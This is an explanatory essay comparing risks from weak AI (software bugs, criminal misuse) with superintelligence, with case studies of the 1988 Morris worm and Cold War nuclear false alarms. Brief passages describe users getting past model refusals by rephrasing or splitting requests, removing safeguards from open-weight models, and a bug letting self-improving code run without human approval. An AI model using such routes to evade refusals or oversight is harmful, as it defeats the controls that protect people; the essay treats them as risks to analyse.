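# The dangers of weak AI: software bugs, misuse and the comparison with superintelligence

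## The two arguments and the terms they use

Weak AI, or narrow AI, is software that does one task or one kind of task, such as trading shares, ranking search results or playing chess. The best-known warnings about artificial intelligence are that superintelligent machines, which would outthink people in nearly every field, would escape human control. Since about 2013 several computer scientists and writers have replied that a program does not have to be superintelligent to cause a disaster. Some of them point to bugs, since a mistake in a simple system can do great damage if the system runs something important. Others are concerned about misuse, since a criminal can use a simple system as easily as anyone else. Most of them consider these dangers nearer than superintelligence, and some see no reason to worry about superintelligence yet.

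### Terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, defines narrow AI as a system for one specific task or a few very similar ones. Strong AI is a system that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. The report calls this artificial general intelligence and treats it as hypothetical. Philosophers also use "strong AI" for a conscious machine, which is a separate question. Superintelligence is a system far more capable than any human in nearly every field.

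The chatbots and coding assistants of the 2020s fall between these two extremes. They are general models, which handle many kinds of task but don't match people at every one. The European Union's AI Act defines such a model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks".

A bug is an error in code, data or settings that makes software do what its makers did not intend. Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. A bug may well lead to a loss of control, but most bugs do not, because somebody notices and switches the system off.

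The fear of permanently losing control of AI owes much to a short argument by the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than people can, which could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good did not think bigger computers alone would start it, and expected that designers would first have to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote the argument,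 including this condition, in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. An intelligence explosion is one kind of runaway process, a process that feeds its own growth faster than people can step in, but other kinds involve no intelligence.

Several of those who worried about bugs did not believe in Good's explosion. Thomas Dietterich, then president of the main professional association for AI researchers, and Eric Horvitz, then head of a Microsoft research laboratory, argued in *Rise of Concerns about AI* (2015) that endless self-improvement runs counter to what computer scientists know about the limits on algorithms for learning and reasoning. They added that nobody had studied the possibility formally, and that a system redesigning itself might still make large jumps in competence. Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, objected in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*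 (2017) that the idea treats intelligence as a single line, rather like IQ, along which machines approach and then pass people. He saw many kinds of intelligence, with each AI system very strong in one small area and useless everywhere else. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example, beat the world champion but could not move the pieces on a physical board.

### The bug argument

If the machines are not about to become brilliant, the danger has to come from their being stupid. This argument is scattered over five texts by five people, none of whom wrote it out step by step. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

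1. How much harm a program can do depends mainly on what people have put under its control, and much less on how intelligent it is.
2. Complex software contains errors that testing does not fully remove, and AI software is harder to check than most.
3. A weak system understands nothing outside its task, so it carries on when it is wrong.
4. Such systems act faster than people can follow.
5. People keep putting more under the control of such systems, partly because they overrate them.
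6. Therefore an error in a weak system can cause serious harm, and no superintelligence has to exist for this to happen.

The argument depends mainly on its first premise. Dietterich and Horvitz imagined an autonomous system with access to devices that can synthesise billions of biologically active molecules, to large parts of the world's financial markets, or to big weapons systems. Such a system, they wrote, "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had made the same point the year before in a *Wall Street Journal* article, *Artificial Intelligence Isn't a Threat–Yet* (2014). He thought superintelligent machines were decades away but worried about the power that people were already handing to automated systems. According to a passage that the security site OODA Loop reprinted in 2015, a machine can do a lot of damage if it is "sufficiently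 empowered". Marcus returned to the point in March 2023, after the arrival of ChatGPT, in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, where he coined the term "Mediocre AI" for systems that are unreliable but very widely used. He argued that one idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world, and that the critical variable is power, which in practice often means access.

The second premise rests on ordinary experience with software. Marcus's example was the stock-market flash crash, in which small bugs that are hard to eliminate cost hundreds of millions of dollars within minutes. The sort of bug that is a nuisance in a shopping list can kill in a driverless car. Dietterich and Horvitz agreed that software errors had already caused deaths, but they also gave the best reason to doubt that the premise is decisive, which is that engineers test and validate the software in autopilots and spacecraft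 to a very high standard. This is harder with AI systems, because a program that has learned its behaviour from data comes with no guarantee that the behaviour is right, and because designers cannot foresee every situation it will meet. The premise is therefore about effort and care, since the checking is possible and the worry is that people will not do it well enough, or at all.

Bugs were only the first of five classes of risk that Dietterich and Horvitz asked their colleagues to work on:

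- programming errors in AI software;
- cyberattacks on AI systems, for instance by someone who tampers with the data a system learns from;
- the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem, in which a system carries out an instruction literally, like a self-driving car that hears "get us to the airport as quickly as possible" and does 125 miles an hour;
- shared autonomy, where control passes quickly between machine and person, as when pilots take over from an autopilot without a clear picture of what the aircraft is doing;
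- effects on jobs and on the distribution of wealth.

The Sorcerer's Apprentice class does not fit neatly into an argument about weak systems. Dietterich and Horvitz remarked that many stories about out-of-control superintelligence are also about people who failed to tell the machine properly what they wanted. If they are right, part of the near danger and part of the far danger are the same problem at two levels of capability, and greater intelligence does not by itself remove it.

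The third premise, which comes from Bundy, is that a medical system may recommend the wrong treatment for a disease outside its range because nothing in the program represents where its competence ends. Bundy wanted designers to give such a system a model of its own limits so that it can warn its users and call for help. George Dvorsky's April 2013 Gizmodo article, *How Much Longer Before Our First AI Catastrophe?*, gives the example of IBM's quiz program Watson, which beat the best human players at *Jeopardy!* in 2011 but answered "Toronto" in the category "U.S. Cities". Watson's lead researcher admitted to not knowing why it got particular questions right or wrong.

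The argument about speed also comes from Dvorsky. He worried less about how powerful a narrow system would be than about how quickly it would do damage, which could be complete before anyone understood what was happening. He saw share trading, where programs could make up to 500 transactions a second, as a preview of what would happen to other vital systems as they sped up.

On the fifth premise, Bundy thought people mistake narrow skill for general intelligence. A human who beats everyone at Go is probably clever in other ways, so people assume a Go program is too, and then trust it with work it cannot do. Bundy granted that AI systems are not unique in having bugs or limited expertise, but thought people's unrealistic expectations set them apart. If the problem is buggy software with too much authority, much of the evidence for the danger of weak AI will come from programs with no AI in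 them.

The five authors disagree about how bad a disaster caused by weak AI could get. Dvorsky's list included a dead electric grid, damaged nuclear plants and a worldwide economic collapse. He still thought a disaster before the singularity (another name for Good's explosion) would be containable, "But just barely." He offered little support for the claim that it would be containable. By the end of the article he only hoped that the event would be containable and fairly minor, and he warned that disabling the faulty program in time might not be easy. His reasoning seems to be that a narrow system, unlike a superintelligence, does not improve itself while people are trying to stop it. That is a fair reason to expect containment, but it leaves open how much damage the system would do first.

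Bundy set a much lower limit on the possible harm. He argued that machines that are "too dumb" threaten individual people but not humanity. He allowed one exception, in which people let a dumb machine release weapons of mass destruction on its own, as he believed an American missile-defence plan of the 1980s would have done. The exception follows from the first premise. In Bundy's ordinary cases, the harm stays small because people have connected the machine to things that can do only limited damage. The machine's stupidity can't be the reason, because the machine in the exceptional case is just as stupid.

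### The malicious-hands argument

The second argument, about misuse, does not depend on any error. Simple AI tools already exist, many people can afford them, and they work for anyone who has them.

Most software is obedient. A program that designs molecules or searches for security holes cannot judge what its owner wants the results for. General models are a partial exception, since their makers train them to refuse some requests, but Bengio and colleagues found that users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Cheap AI also changes who can attack. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a philosophical study of the sceptics' case, describes how AI spreads expert knowledge, including knowledge about deadly pathogens, and so raises the number of people who could do serious harm.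 Marcus took his examples of more everyday crimes from a 2023 report by Europol, the European police agency, whose analysts expected language models to make fraudulent messages faster to write, more convincing and far more numerous.

The third part of the argument is that the tools already exist, so it doesn't depend on forecasts about future machines. Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026, criminal groups and state-linked attackers were using general models in their operations. Some of these are open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. The maker of such a model cannot withdraw it, and people who run it privately can remove its safeguards more easily and use it unmonitored.

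The argument does not establish how much harm the tool adds. A criminal who used an AI model might have managed nearly as well with a search engine. Bengio and colleagues use the term marginal risk for the amount by which a model raises the danger beyond what existing technology poses. For weapons, marginal risk also depends on how much the need for materials and laboratory skill still holds people back, which they thought hard to tell. In computer security, defenders have AI as well, and it was unclear to them whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

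The two arguments often appear side by side, sometimes in one sentence, as when Dvorsky pictures damage done "either accidentally, or by a malicious script kiddie". Neither implies the other. The bug argument would hold even if everyone meant well. Flawless software would strengthen the malicious-hands argument, because attackers, too, prefer tools that work. The two problems also need different remedies, since better testing doesn't stop criminals and restricting who may use a tool doesn't fix its bugs. The arguments overlap at one point, Dietterich and Horvitz's second class, because a security hole is a bug that becomes dangerous when somebody looks for it.

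The two arguments also depend on opposite properties of the machine. In the bug argument, a system is dangerous because it is incompetent, so one might hope that a more capable system would make fewer such mistakes. In the malicious-hands argument, a system is dangerous because it is good at something, so more capability seems to make it more dangerous.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

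Writers who compare weak AI with superintelligence tend to slide between three claims.

The mildest claim is that weak AI is already dangerous. Marcus, Bundy, and Dietterich and Horvitz all held this view, and a single well-documented accident is enough to support it. Dvorsky did not quite agree. In 2013 he thought the world's infrastructure was not yet connected enough for anything really terrible to happen, and he expected the vulnerable period to begin by the 2040s, if not sooner. Recent statistics on AI incidents give the claim only loose support. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) combines records up to August 2026 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, with safety tests and expert opinion, and concludes that real-world pressure from AI risks is rising. But it covers the most advanced general models rather than weak AI.

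A stronger claim is that weak AI is more dangerous than superintelligence in the near term. Accidents alone cannot prove this, because the comparison also requires an estimate of how likely superintelligence is in that period. Marcus made the claim carefully in 2014, calling mediocre programs "the clear and present danger, if not the greatest long-term danger". The security expert Bruce Schneier made a similar argument in a 2018 book, which he quotes in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023). He was less worried about AI than about the technologies that lead up to it, such as automation and machine learning, whose security risks were already present. In his view, most of the risks of driverless cars already exist in ordinary internet-connected cars.

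Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, tried to show that the risk from superintelligence is small. His 2017 Scientific American essay, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, quotes the engineer Alan Winfield, who listed five conditions for a catastrophe. People must build an AI equal to a human; it must come to understand fully how it works; it must succeed in making itself superintelligent; it must start to consume resources; and people must fail to shut it down. Winfield judged the risk improbable though not impossible. If each condition has a 50 per cent chance of being met once the earlier ones have been, the probability of all five is about 3 per cent. If each has a 90 per cent chance, it is about 59 per cent. The number of conditions therefore tells us very little without well-supported estimates of their probabilities, and those estimates change as the technology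 does. The period meant by "near term" also changes. For people writing between 2013 and 2017, it included the middle of the 2020s.

The boldest claim, which Bundy made outright, is that worry about superintelligence distracts from the dangers of weak AI. This does not follow from the other two claims, since a society can attend to a small danger and a large one at the same time. It also assumes that attention or money spent on one danger comes at the expense of the other, and Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence for that. Marcus shared most of Bundy's worries but rejected the claim in 2023, pointing out that sepsis kills fewer people than cancer, yet nobody concludes that doctors should stop treating sepsis. Dietterich and Horvitz also wanted research on loss of control to continue, though they judged the risk very small and far off.

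Swoboda and colleagues also reconstruct the "argument from human frailty", a subtler relative of the distraction claim. Its first premise is that AI endangers humanity only in combination with human failings, whether careless design, reckless use or malice. Since there are good reasons to work on those failings anyway, its conclusion is that there is little need to spend much on scenarios of machine takeover. Swoboda and colleagues reply that the first premise is either doubtful or empty. Many researchers working separately, none of them careless, might together produce something dangerous. If a defender answers that the researchers' lack of coordination was itself a human failing, then every harm from any technology counts as a result of human frailty, and the advice to reduce that frailty no longer gives any practical guidance.

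### Expected harm

The usual way to compare a likely accident with an unlikely catastrophe is by expected harm, the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. Official definitions of risk, such as the one in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), also combine the probability of a harm with its severity.

If a software failure has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a given year and would cost $1 billion, its expected harm is $500 million. If a far worse event has a one in 1,000 chance and would cost $10 trillion, its expected harm is $10 billion, twenty times as much, although it will almost certainly not happen that year. If the chance of the worse event is instead one in 100,000, its expected harm drops to $100 million, and the ordinary failure becomes the greater danger. The ranking depends on a probability that nobody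 can measure. Marcus floated a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe in a thought experiment, but wrote of the real figure that "We have no earthly idea", except that it is not zero.

The damage figure is also hard to estimate because it depends on how long a failure lasts. A failure that costs $1 billion a day costs $3 billion if engineers repair it in three days. If nobody can repair it, it costs $365 billion in the first year, and the total keeps rising. Much of the total therefore depends on whether people can reverse the failure. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control partly as having "no clear path to regaining control", and ASIS International, a security association, notes in its summary of their survey that regaining control may be expensive or even impossible.

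People can also learn from reversible disasters. Dvorsky expected the first AI catastrophe to prompt people to act before worse ones came, and most safety engineering has developed by learning from accidents. This method fails if the first accident is irreversible. Swoboda and colleagues give this as their main reason for treating AI differently from other technologies. They argue that if superintelligence does threaten human survival, people probably get only one chance to respond correctly. By the same reasoning, a modest probability of a permanent loss can outweigh a long series of accidents that people can recover from.

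Irreversible harm does not require superintelligence. A crude warning system could start a nuclear war, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once copies are on private computers. For each accident or attack, whether the harm can be reversed is a separate question from how intelligent the system was.

### Less capable and more capable systems

The early versions of these arguments all assume that one can tell weak AI from strong AI, which was easy in 2015. In *Machines Won't Be Thinking Anytime Soon*, Marcus (2015) saw rapid progress in narrow applications and almost none towards strong AI. He listed tasks that no open-ended system could do, including writing an essay that would pass a first-year college course and passing a science exam for 13-year-olds. Bundy expected the areas where AI is useful to widen gradually, producing a "zoo" of specialised machines rather than a general-purpose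 one. General models have since cast doubt on that forecast. Bengio and colleagues reported that by February 2026 leading systems could pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine.

The same systems still failed at some basic tasks. Bengio and colleagues call their abilities "jagged", which fits Bundy's picture of intelligence as many separate skills better than it fits his zoo. A general model can draft a legal argument but cite a case that does not exist. It is too broad to count as weak AI and too uneven to count as strong AI. The boundary between narrow and general AI is also a matter of judgement. Bengio and colleagues count models that predict the structure of many classes of molecule as general-purpose, because scientists can adapt them to other tasks, but someone else might call them narrow tools for chemists.

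Because so many systems fall between weak AI and superintelligence, the workable comparison is between less capable and more capable systems. The question for any accident or attack is then whether a more capable system in the same position, with the same access, would have done less or more harm.

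## The Morris worm of 1988: a program that copied itself too often

An early test of these arguments was a program that contained no AI. On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the internet. It could not learn and did nothing but spread. By the next morning it was running on thousands of machines, many of which could do no other work.

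Morris's program was a worm, a program that runs by itself and sends complete working copies of itself to other machines, whereas a virus attaches itself to another program. Researchers at Xerox had built worms around 1980 to do useful work on a network, and some got away during tests, according to *The Internet Worm Program* by Eugene Spafford (1988), although Dvorsky, writing for Gizmodo, called Morris's the first worm in history. Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, worked from code that several groups had reconstructed from captured copies of Morris's worm.

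### How it spread

The internet of 1988 linked about 60,000 computers and served mainly researchers. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, described the outbreak in *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989). The worm exploited flaws in two standard programs, guessed weak passwords, and used a feature that let people move between trusted computers without a password. Once inside a machine, it looked up the addresses of others and tried to spread to them. The first reports came in at 9 p.m. Eastern time, and by early morning the worm had reached most of the country's major research centres.

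Some of this was avoidable. In May 1988, students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, apparently broke in through a flaw much like one the worm later used. According to *A Tour of the Worm*, by Donn Seeley of the University of Utah, a Santa Cruz administrator noticed a similar bug in Berkeley's widely used software and wrote to Berkeley about it, but nobody grasped how serious it was.

Dvorsky presents the worm as an attempt to measure the size of the internet that went wrong by accident. The code gives this little support, since Spafford found nothing in it that could report a count. One routine was apparently meant to send a single byte to a computer at Berkeley about once in every 15 infections, but it did not work, and Spafford thought it might have been a decoy. Cornell appointed a commission, whose findings the university's newspaper summarised in an article that circulated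 online as *a nice summary of the Cornell report* (1989). The commission concluded that Morris probably meant the worm to spread widely but not to destroy data, and it found no evidence that he meant it to copy itself uncontrollably. The case therefore belongs under both arguments, because the break-ins were misuse and the overload was, as far as anyone can tell, a bug.

### The one-in-seven rule

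Morris realized that a machine full of copies would attract attention, so he had each new copy check for another on the same machine. If it found one, the two exchanged random numbers to pick a loser with even odds, and the loser marked itself to quit. With that check alone, each machine would have ended up with one copy, however many arrived.

About one new copy in seven skipped the check for an existing copy and stayed for good. eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*, citing court documents, says Morris did this because he feared that administrators would defeat the worm by running a fake program that always answered "yes, there is a copy here".

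Suppose that 70 copies arrive at one machine. About ten skip the check and become permanent. Random choices eliminate all but one of the other 60, leaving about 11 copies, and the number keeps rising as more arrive. According to Seeley, Utah's main computer-science machine, a VAX 8600, normally had an average of between 0.5 and 2 jobs running or waiting to run in the evening. It became noticeably slow at 5 and drastically slow above 20. If each copy of the worm keeps one job going most of the time, ten permanent copies would take this machine well past 5, and a smaller computer would have had less spare capacity. About 140 arrivals would take it to 20. That many arrivals was plausible. Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident* reports that a machine in the University of Chicago's physics department recorded more than 225 attempted infections in seven and a half hours. Had every attempt succeeded,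 about 32 permanent copies would have been running there.

The same fraction explains why the whole network filled up. A copy that sends itself to 14 machines where the worm is already running leaves, on average, two permanent copies behind. If each of those does the same, there are more than 1,000 after ten rounds. The total grows whenever a copy can reach more than seven occupied machines, and on a university network it often could. Morris needed some copies to ignore the answer, but he set the fraction far too high. At one in 1,000, a copy would have had to reach more than 1,000 occupied machines for the total to grow.

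Spafford considered the rule "likely the primary cause" of the overload, while Seeley listed it as one of several. A copy that lost the coin toss went on guessing passwords for some time before it quit. Any error during the check also made a copy permanent, and such errors were more likely on a busy machine, so the overload made itself worse. New copies did not inherit their parent's list of infected machines, so they kept attacking the computer they had just come from.

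At Utah the VAX became unusable 77 minutes after the worm arrived. An administrator, Jeff Forys, killed all the copies 14 minutes later. Within another 21 minutes, neighbouring computers had sent new copies and the load had reached an average of 27 jobs, higher than most of the earlier readings, so Forys shut the machine down.

### The size of the harm

The usual figure for the number of infected machines is 6,000, which the FBI's *The Morris Worm* (2018) repeats. GAO traced it to an estimate that the worm had infected 10 per cent of the computers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Somebody then applied 10 per cent to the whole internet, although other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network estimated between 1,000 and 3,000. Spafford first wrote that less than 5 per cent of machines were infected,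 which would be under 3,000, but gave 3,000 to 6,000 in a later retrospective, *A Failure to Learn from the Past*. The evidence supports little more than the Cornell commission's statement that the number was "surely in the thousands".

The cost estimates are even less reliable, ranging from $10,000 to $96 million. Dvorsky's range of $10,000 to $100,000 is almost certainly too low, because the losses of two government laboratories together exceed its maximum, before counting any universities. NASA's Ames Research Center told GAO that it had lost $72,500, and Lawrence Livermore reported $100,000, mostly in staff time. An association of computer security companies estimated $96 million, which the Cornell commission dismissed as "grossly exaggerated" and "self-serving". Even with 6,000 infected machines, that would be $16,000 for each, which is hard to believe when most sites were rid of the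 worm in two days. The Harvard researcher's range of $100,000 to $10 million is more believable but still very wide, and nobody made an official estimate.

The worm wasted its victims' time but did not delete or alter their files or steal data. This was partly luck, since experts told GAO that a few changes would have let the program erase files, or alter them unnoticed for weeks. The harm was also limited because the worm did not reach classified or operational military systems. Peter Denning (1989), a computer scientist working under contract to NASA, cautioned that we can learn little about the closed networks used for critical operations from an attack on an open one. In terms of the bug argument, people had given the worm access to thousands of computers, but those computers controlled very little that could hurt anyone.

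### How people stopped it

Killing copies of the worm did not work while neighbouring machines were still sending new ones, so administrators had to close the routes by which it came in. Until they knew what those routes were, many disconnected their machines. Researchers at Berkeley and MIT captured copies on the first night and analysed them. By 5 a.m. on Thursday, less than 12 hours after the outbreak began, the Berkeley group had published temporary measures, and by late that night it had posted fixes for both faulty programs. A group at Purdue found a simpler defence that exploited a mistake in the worm's installation routine. Most sites had eliminated the worm by Friday evening.

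The people fighting the worm depended on the network it was attacking. Spafford could not read a warning from Berkeley on Thursday morning because the worm had overloaded the computer that held his mail. During the first night, Andy Sudduth, a friend at Harvard whom Morris had telephoned, anonymously posted three correct instructions for stopping the worm. The message was stuck for more than a day behind a gateway that its operators had shut down to keep the worm out. But the network also let experts across the country exchange code and repairs within hours, and Spafford thought its openness had helped to defeat the worm as well as spread it.

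Nobody had been in charge of the response, and GAO found that users did not know whom to tell and that some administrators lacked the skill to recognise the attack or install the repairs. On 8 November the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, gathered researchers and officials to review the episode. Their first recommendation, in a list Lawrence Castro sent out as *Recommendations from the 8 November 1988 Post Mortem of the Virus Propagation*, was to set up a central coordination centre. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, soon set up the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University. The team, which could only advise, had a staff of five and more than 100 specialists on call. GAO dates its creation to mid-November, while Spafford says that a separate break-in on 29 November prompted it. The Department of Energy started its own centre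 in February 1989.

Cornell suspended Morris for at least a year. He later became the first person convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 and was fined $10,000. In 1991, an appeals court held that prosecutors did not have to prove that he meant to cause the losses, so a person who deliberately breaks into computers is responsible for damage caused by bugs in the program he uses.

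### Whether a better program would have done more harm

If the worm had properly limited its number of copies, it would have used little computing time and the machines would have kept working. It would also have been more dangerous, because people would have taken longer to notice it. Spafford attributed its quick discovery to the uncontrolled copying that did the damage.

Other faults limited the worm's spread. A bug appears to have kept it from searching local networks for new victims. One of its methods of attack worked only on VAX computers, although the Sun machines it also targeted had the same security flaw. Spafford asked three graduate students to write the missing Sun code, and they did it in under three hours. He judged the worm's code mediocre and said he could think of several dozen people who could write a far more virulent version. Greater capability would therefore have helped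 the victims only if the author had also wanted to spare them, and a program that hides better gives its author more time to do whatever he wants.

### Runaway copying and runaway improvement

The Morris worm and Good's intelligence explosion are both runaway processes, but the worm only increased the number of programs, and each copy had the same abilities as the last. In an intelligence explosion, each generation is more capable than the one before, including at producing the next.

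People could stop the worm in two days because every copy had the same abilities, so a repair that kept out one copy kept out all of them. Copying also did not increase the types of computer the worm could infect. Ohio State University escaped entirely because the worm could not run on any of its known computers. A program that improved might have found a new way in after administrators closed the old ones, or learned to run on Ohio State's machines.

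Repeated self-improvement does not have to produce runaway growth either. If each generation is 10 per cent more capable than its parent, the fiftieth is about 117 times as capable as the original. But if the first gain is 10 per cent and every later gain is half the one before, capability levels off about 21 per cent above the original. An explosion requires gains that do not shrink too fast, and Dietterich and Horvitz's doubts about endless self-improvement apply to this condition.

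To turn the worm into an improving program, a bug would have had to improve the code that a copy passed on, and later generations would have had to keep the change. The worm sent out identical files, and its copies did not inherit even a list of addresses. Most random changes to software break it. An occasional change might have helped a copy spread, and such copies would have become more common, much as in biological evolution, but they would have been no better at programming. However long it ran, the worm could not have done the part that took three students an afternoon, because nothing in it could write code.

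A bug could matter much more in a program that can already write and test better versions of itself, because it would only have to remove a limit on that ability, for instance by letting each new version run without a person's approval. Morris's one-in-seven rule similarly undid the limit on a program that could already copy itself. No such self-improving program existed in 1988. The coding models of the 2020s do write and test software, which makes such a bug easier to imagine, but whether an intelligence explosion followed would still depend on how quickly the gains shrank from one version to the next.

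## False alarms in nuclear warning systems

The Morris worm did little lasting harm, partly because the computers it infected controlled almost nothing that could hurt people. An error in a nuclear warning system could do far more harm. The software has a fairly simple job: it combines signals from radars and satellites and reports whether missiles seem to be on the way. But leaders who receive such a report may have only minutes to decide whether to fire back, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. Four of the best-known false alarms happened between 1960 and 1983, in systems that contained nothing people would now call AI.

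### Four alarms

On 5 October 1960, signals from a new American radar at Thule, in Greenland, indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty, according to David Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015). NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks, went to its highest alert, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. Planners expected the radar network to give at least 15 minutes' warning before impact, according to Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*. In the usual account, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, Roy Slemon, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. Khrushchev was in New York for a United Nations meeting, which made a Soviet attack that day hard to believe. The radar was powerful enough to pick up its own echoes from the moon, which was rising over Norway, and the designers had not programmed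 the computer to discard them.

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers falsely showed another large attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, a technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape of a simulated attack, and the system sent the data out across the American nuclear command network. Other accounts of the cause are vaguer. The National Security Archive attributes the alarm to routine testing of an overworked computer system, and UPI (2019) reports NORAD's commander as saying that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

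Missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. A missile from Soviet territory would have taken about half an hour to arrive. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes because satellites had detected no missiles. The radars showed nothing either, and relations with Moscow were calm enough that some people had doubted the warning from the start. The satellites and radars were a good check on each other. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that the satellites could detect launches almost anywhere on Earth, while the radars could pick up submarine missiles near the coast and long-range missiles that had risen above the horizon.

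The alarm of 3 June 1980 came from a failed 46-cent computer chip. NORAD's computers constantly sent other command posts test messages with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the faulty chip turned some of the zeros into twos. Screens showed 2 incoming missiles, then 0, then 200, according to The Black Vault's *False Nuclear Attack Warning, June 3, 1980*. Missile crews again received preliminary launch warnings, and bomber crews went to their aircraft. They had the same half hour at most, but the fault was recognizable because a real attack does not vanish and come back a hundred times as large. Three days later the computers produced almost the same information. Some bomber crews started their engines, according to a White House memo from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). This time officers dismissed the alarm before it led to a "threat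 assessment" call among senior commanders.

The faults in 1979 and 1980 were in the computers and connections between the sensors and the command posts, so officers could bypass them by asking the radar and satellite stations directly. This did not help when a sensor itself was wrong. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* describes how, on 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon registered an object from space as a submarine-launched missile, and senior commanders held a threat assessment call.

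The best-known Soviet alarm was also a sensor error. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for Oko, a satellite system that watched for American launches. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*, and tensions were high. Oko reported one missile and then four more. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds resembled the glow of rocket engines.

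Petrov judged the report false in less than five minutes, largely on a guess, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. He had learned in training to expect an all-out attack, and five missiles were far too few to cripple the Soviet Union. He also distrusted the satellites, which were fairly new. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that ground radar showed nothing unusual. But those radars would have picked up real missiles only some minutes later, so the lack of a signal was more useful for confirming his guess than for making it.

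The common claim that Petrov saved the world is hard to verify. He did not control any missiles, and an alert had already gone automatically to the general staff, whose officers might have had their own doubts. However, WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, The Man Who Saved The World, Dies At 77* (2017) quotes the arms-control expert Jeffrey Lewis as saying that, under the protocols, Petrov should have reported the attack to his superiors. In the American alarms of 1979 and 1980, people successfully followed a procedure for checking the warning, whereas the check in 1983 was one officer who ignored the procedure.

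### The Strategic Defense Initiative

All four systems could only inform people, who then decided what to do with the weapons. Bundy, who otherwise thinks dumb machines cannot threaten humanity, makes an exception for the Strategic Defense Initiative, which would have removed this human decision. President Ronald Reagan proposed the plan in March 1983, and the physicist Edward Teller was its most famous scientific supporter. In the version Bundy describes, satellites would detect a Soviet launch and powerful x-ray lasers would destroy the missiles from space while they were still climbing.

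Bundy objected that the lasers would have had to fire within seconds, too quickly for a person to be in the loop. Soviet missiles burned their engines for roughly three to five minutes, and Petrov needed most of that time to decide whether an alarm was real. Bundy and many other computer scientists argued that the most likely result was a false positive, which would trigger the war the system was meant to prevent. Earlier warning systems had reacted to a moonrise and a flock of geese, but a person had been there to stop any retaliation. According to Bundy, British defence scientists working on the programme admitted to a group from Edinburgh that they agreed with this argument.

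Bundy does not explain how firing a defensive weapon at nothing would start a war, but the most likely reason is the laser's power source. Teller's x-ray laser drew its energy from a nuclear explosion, so each mistaken shot would have set off a nuclear bomb in space. Soviet commanders who already feared a surprise attack could easily have thought one had begun.

The programme's defenders thought the danger lay in the existing arrangement. Without a defence, a country could answer an attack only by retaliating, and retaliating against a false alarm would kill millions of people. Reagan asked whether it would not be better to save lives than to avenge them. A country that could shoot down some incoming missiles would also be under less pressure to launch its own before they were destroyed, so it could wait to see whether a warning was real. The defence might even stop a single missile launched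 by accident. The Eastport Study Group, a panel that advised the programme in 1985, concluded that engineers could build the software if they divided the system into loosely connected parts.

This is a good reply only for some designs. If the weapon is a small interceptor that destroys a missile by colliding with it, as in later versions of the programme, a false alarm wastes some interceptors and may lead to a harmless rocket being hit. That is much less dangerous than a nuclear explosion. But the other side might still interpret the use of interceptors as part of a first strike, since a country planning one would also want a shield against whatever missiles its enemy had left.

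Bundy says that the critics won the argument and that the government then quietly changed the programme into a more sensible one. The critics probably had some influence, but the cost, disappointing results with the laser and the end of the Cold War would have weakened the original plan anyway.

### Why most alarms would be false

A warning system can be very reliable and still produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 10,000 on any given day. Over thirty years (about 10,957 days), the chance of no false alarms is 0.9999 to the power of 10,957, or about 33 per cent. The chance of at least one is therefore about 67 per cent.

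Suppose also that the chance of a real attack is 0.1 per cent a year, and that the system never misses one. In 1,000 years there would be about one real attack and 36.5 false alarms, so only about 3 per cent of alarms would be real. An officer who knew only that the alarm had gone off should conclude that it was very probably false. The 99.9 per cent at Thule cannot have been the probability that the Soviet Union was attacking, because that probability depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm, which radar cannot detect.

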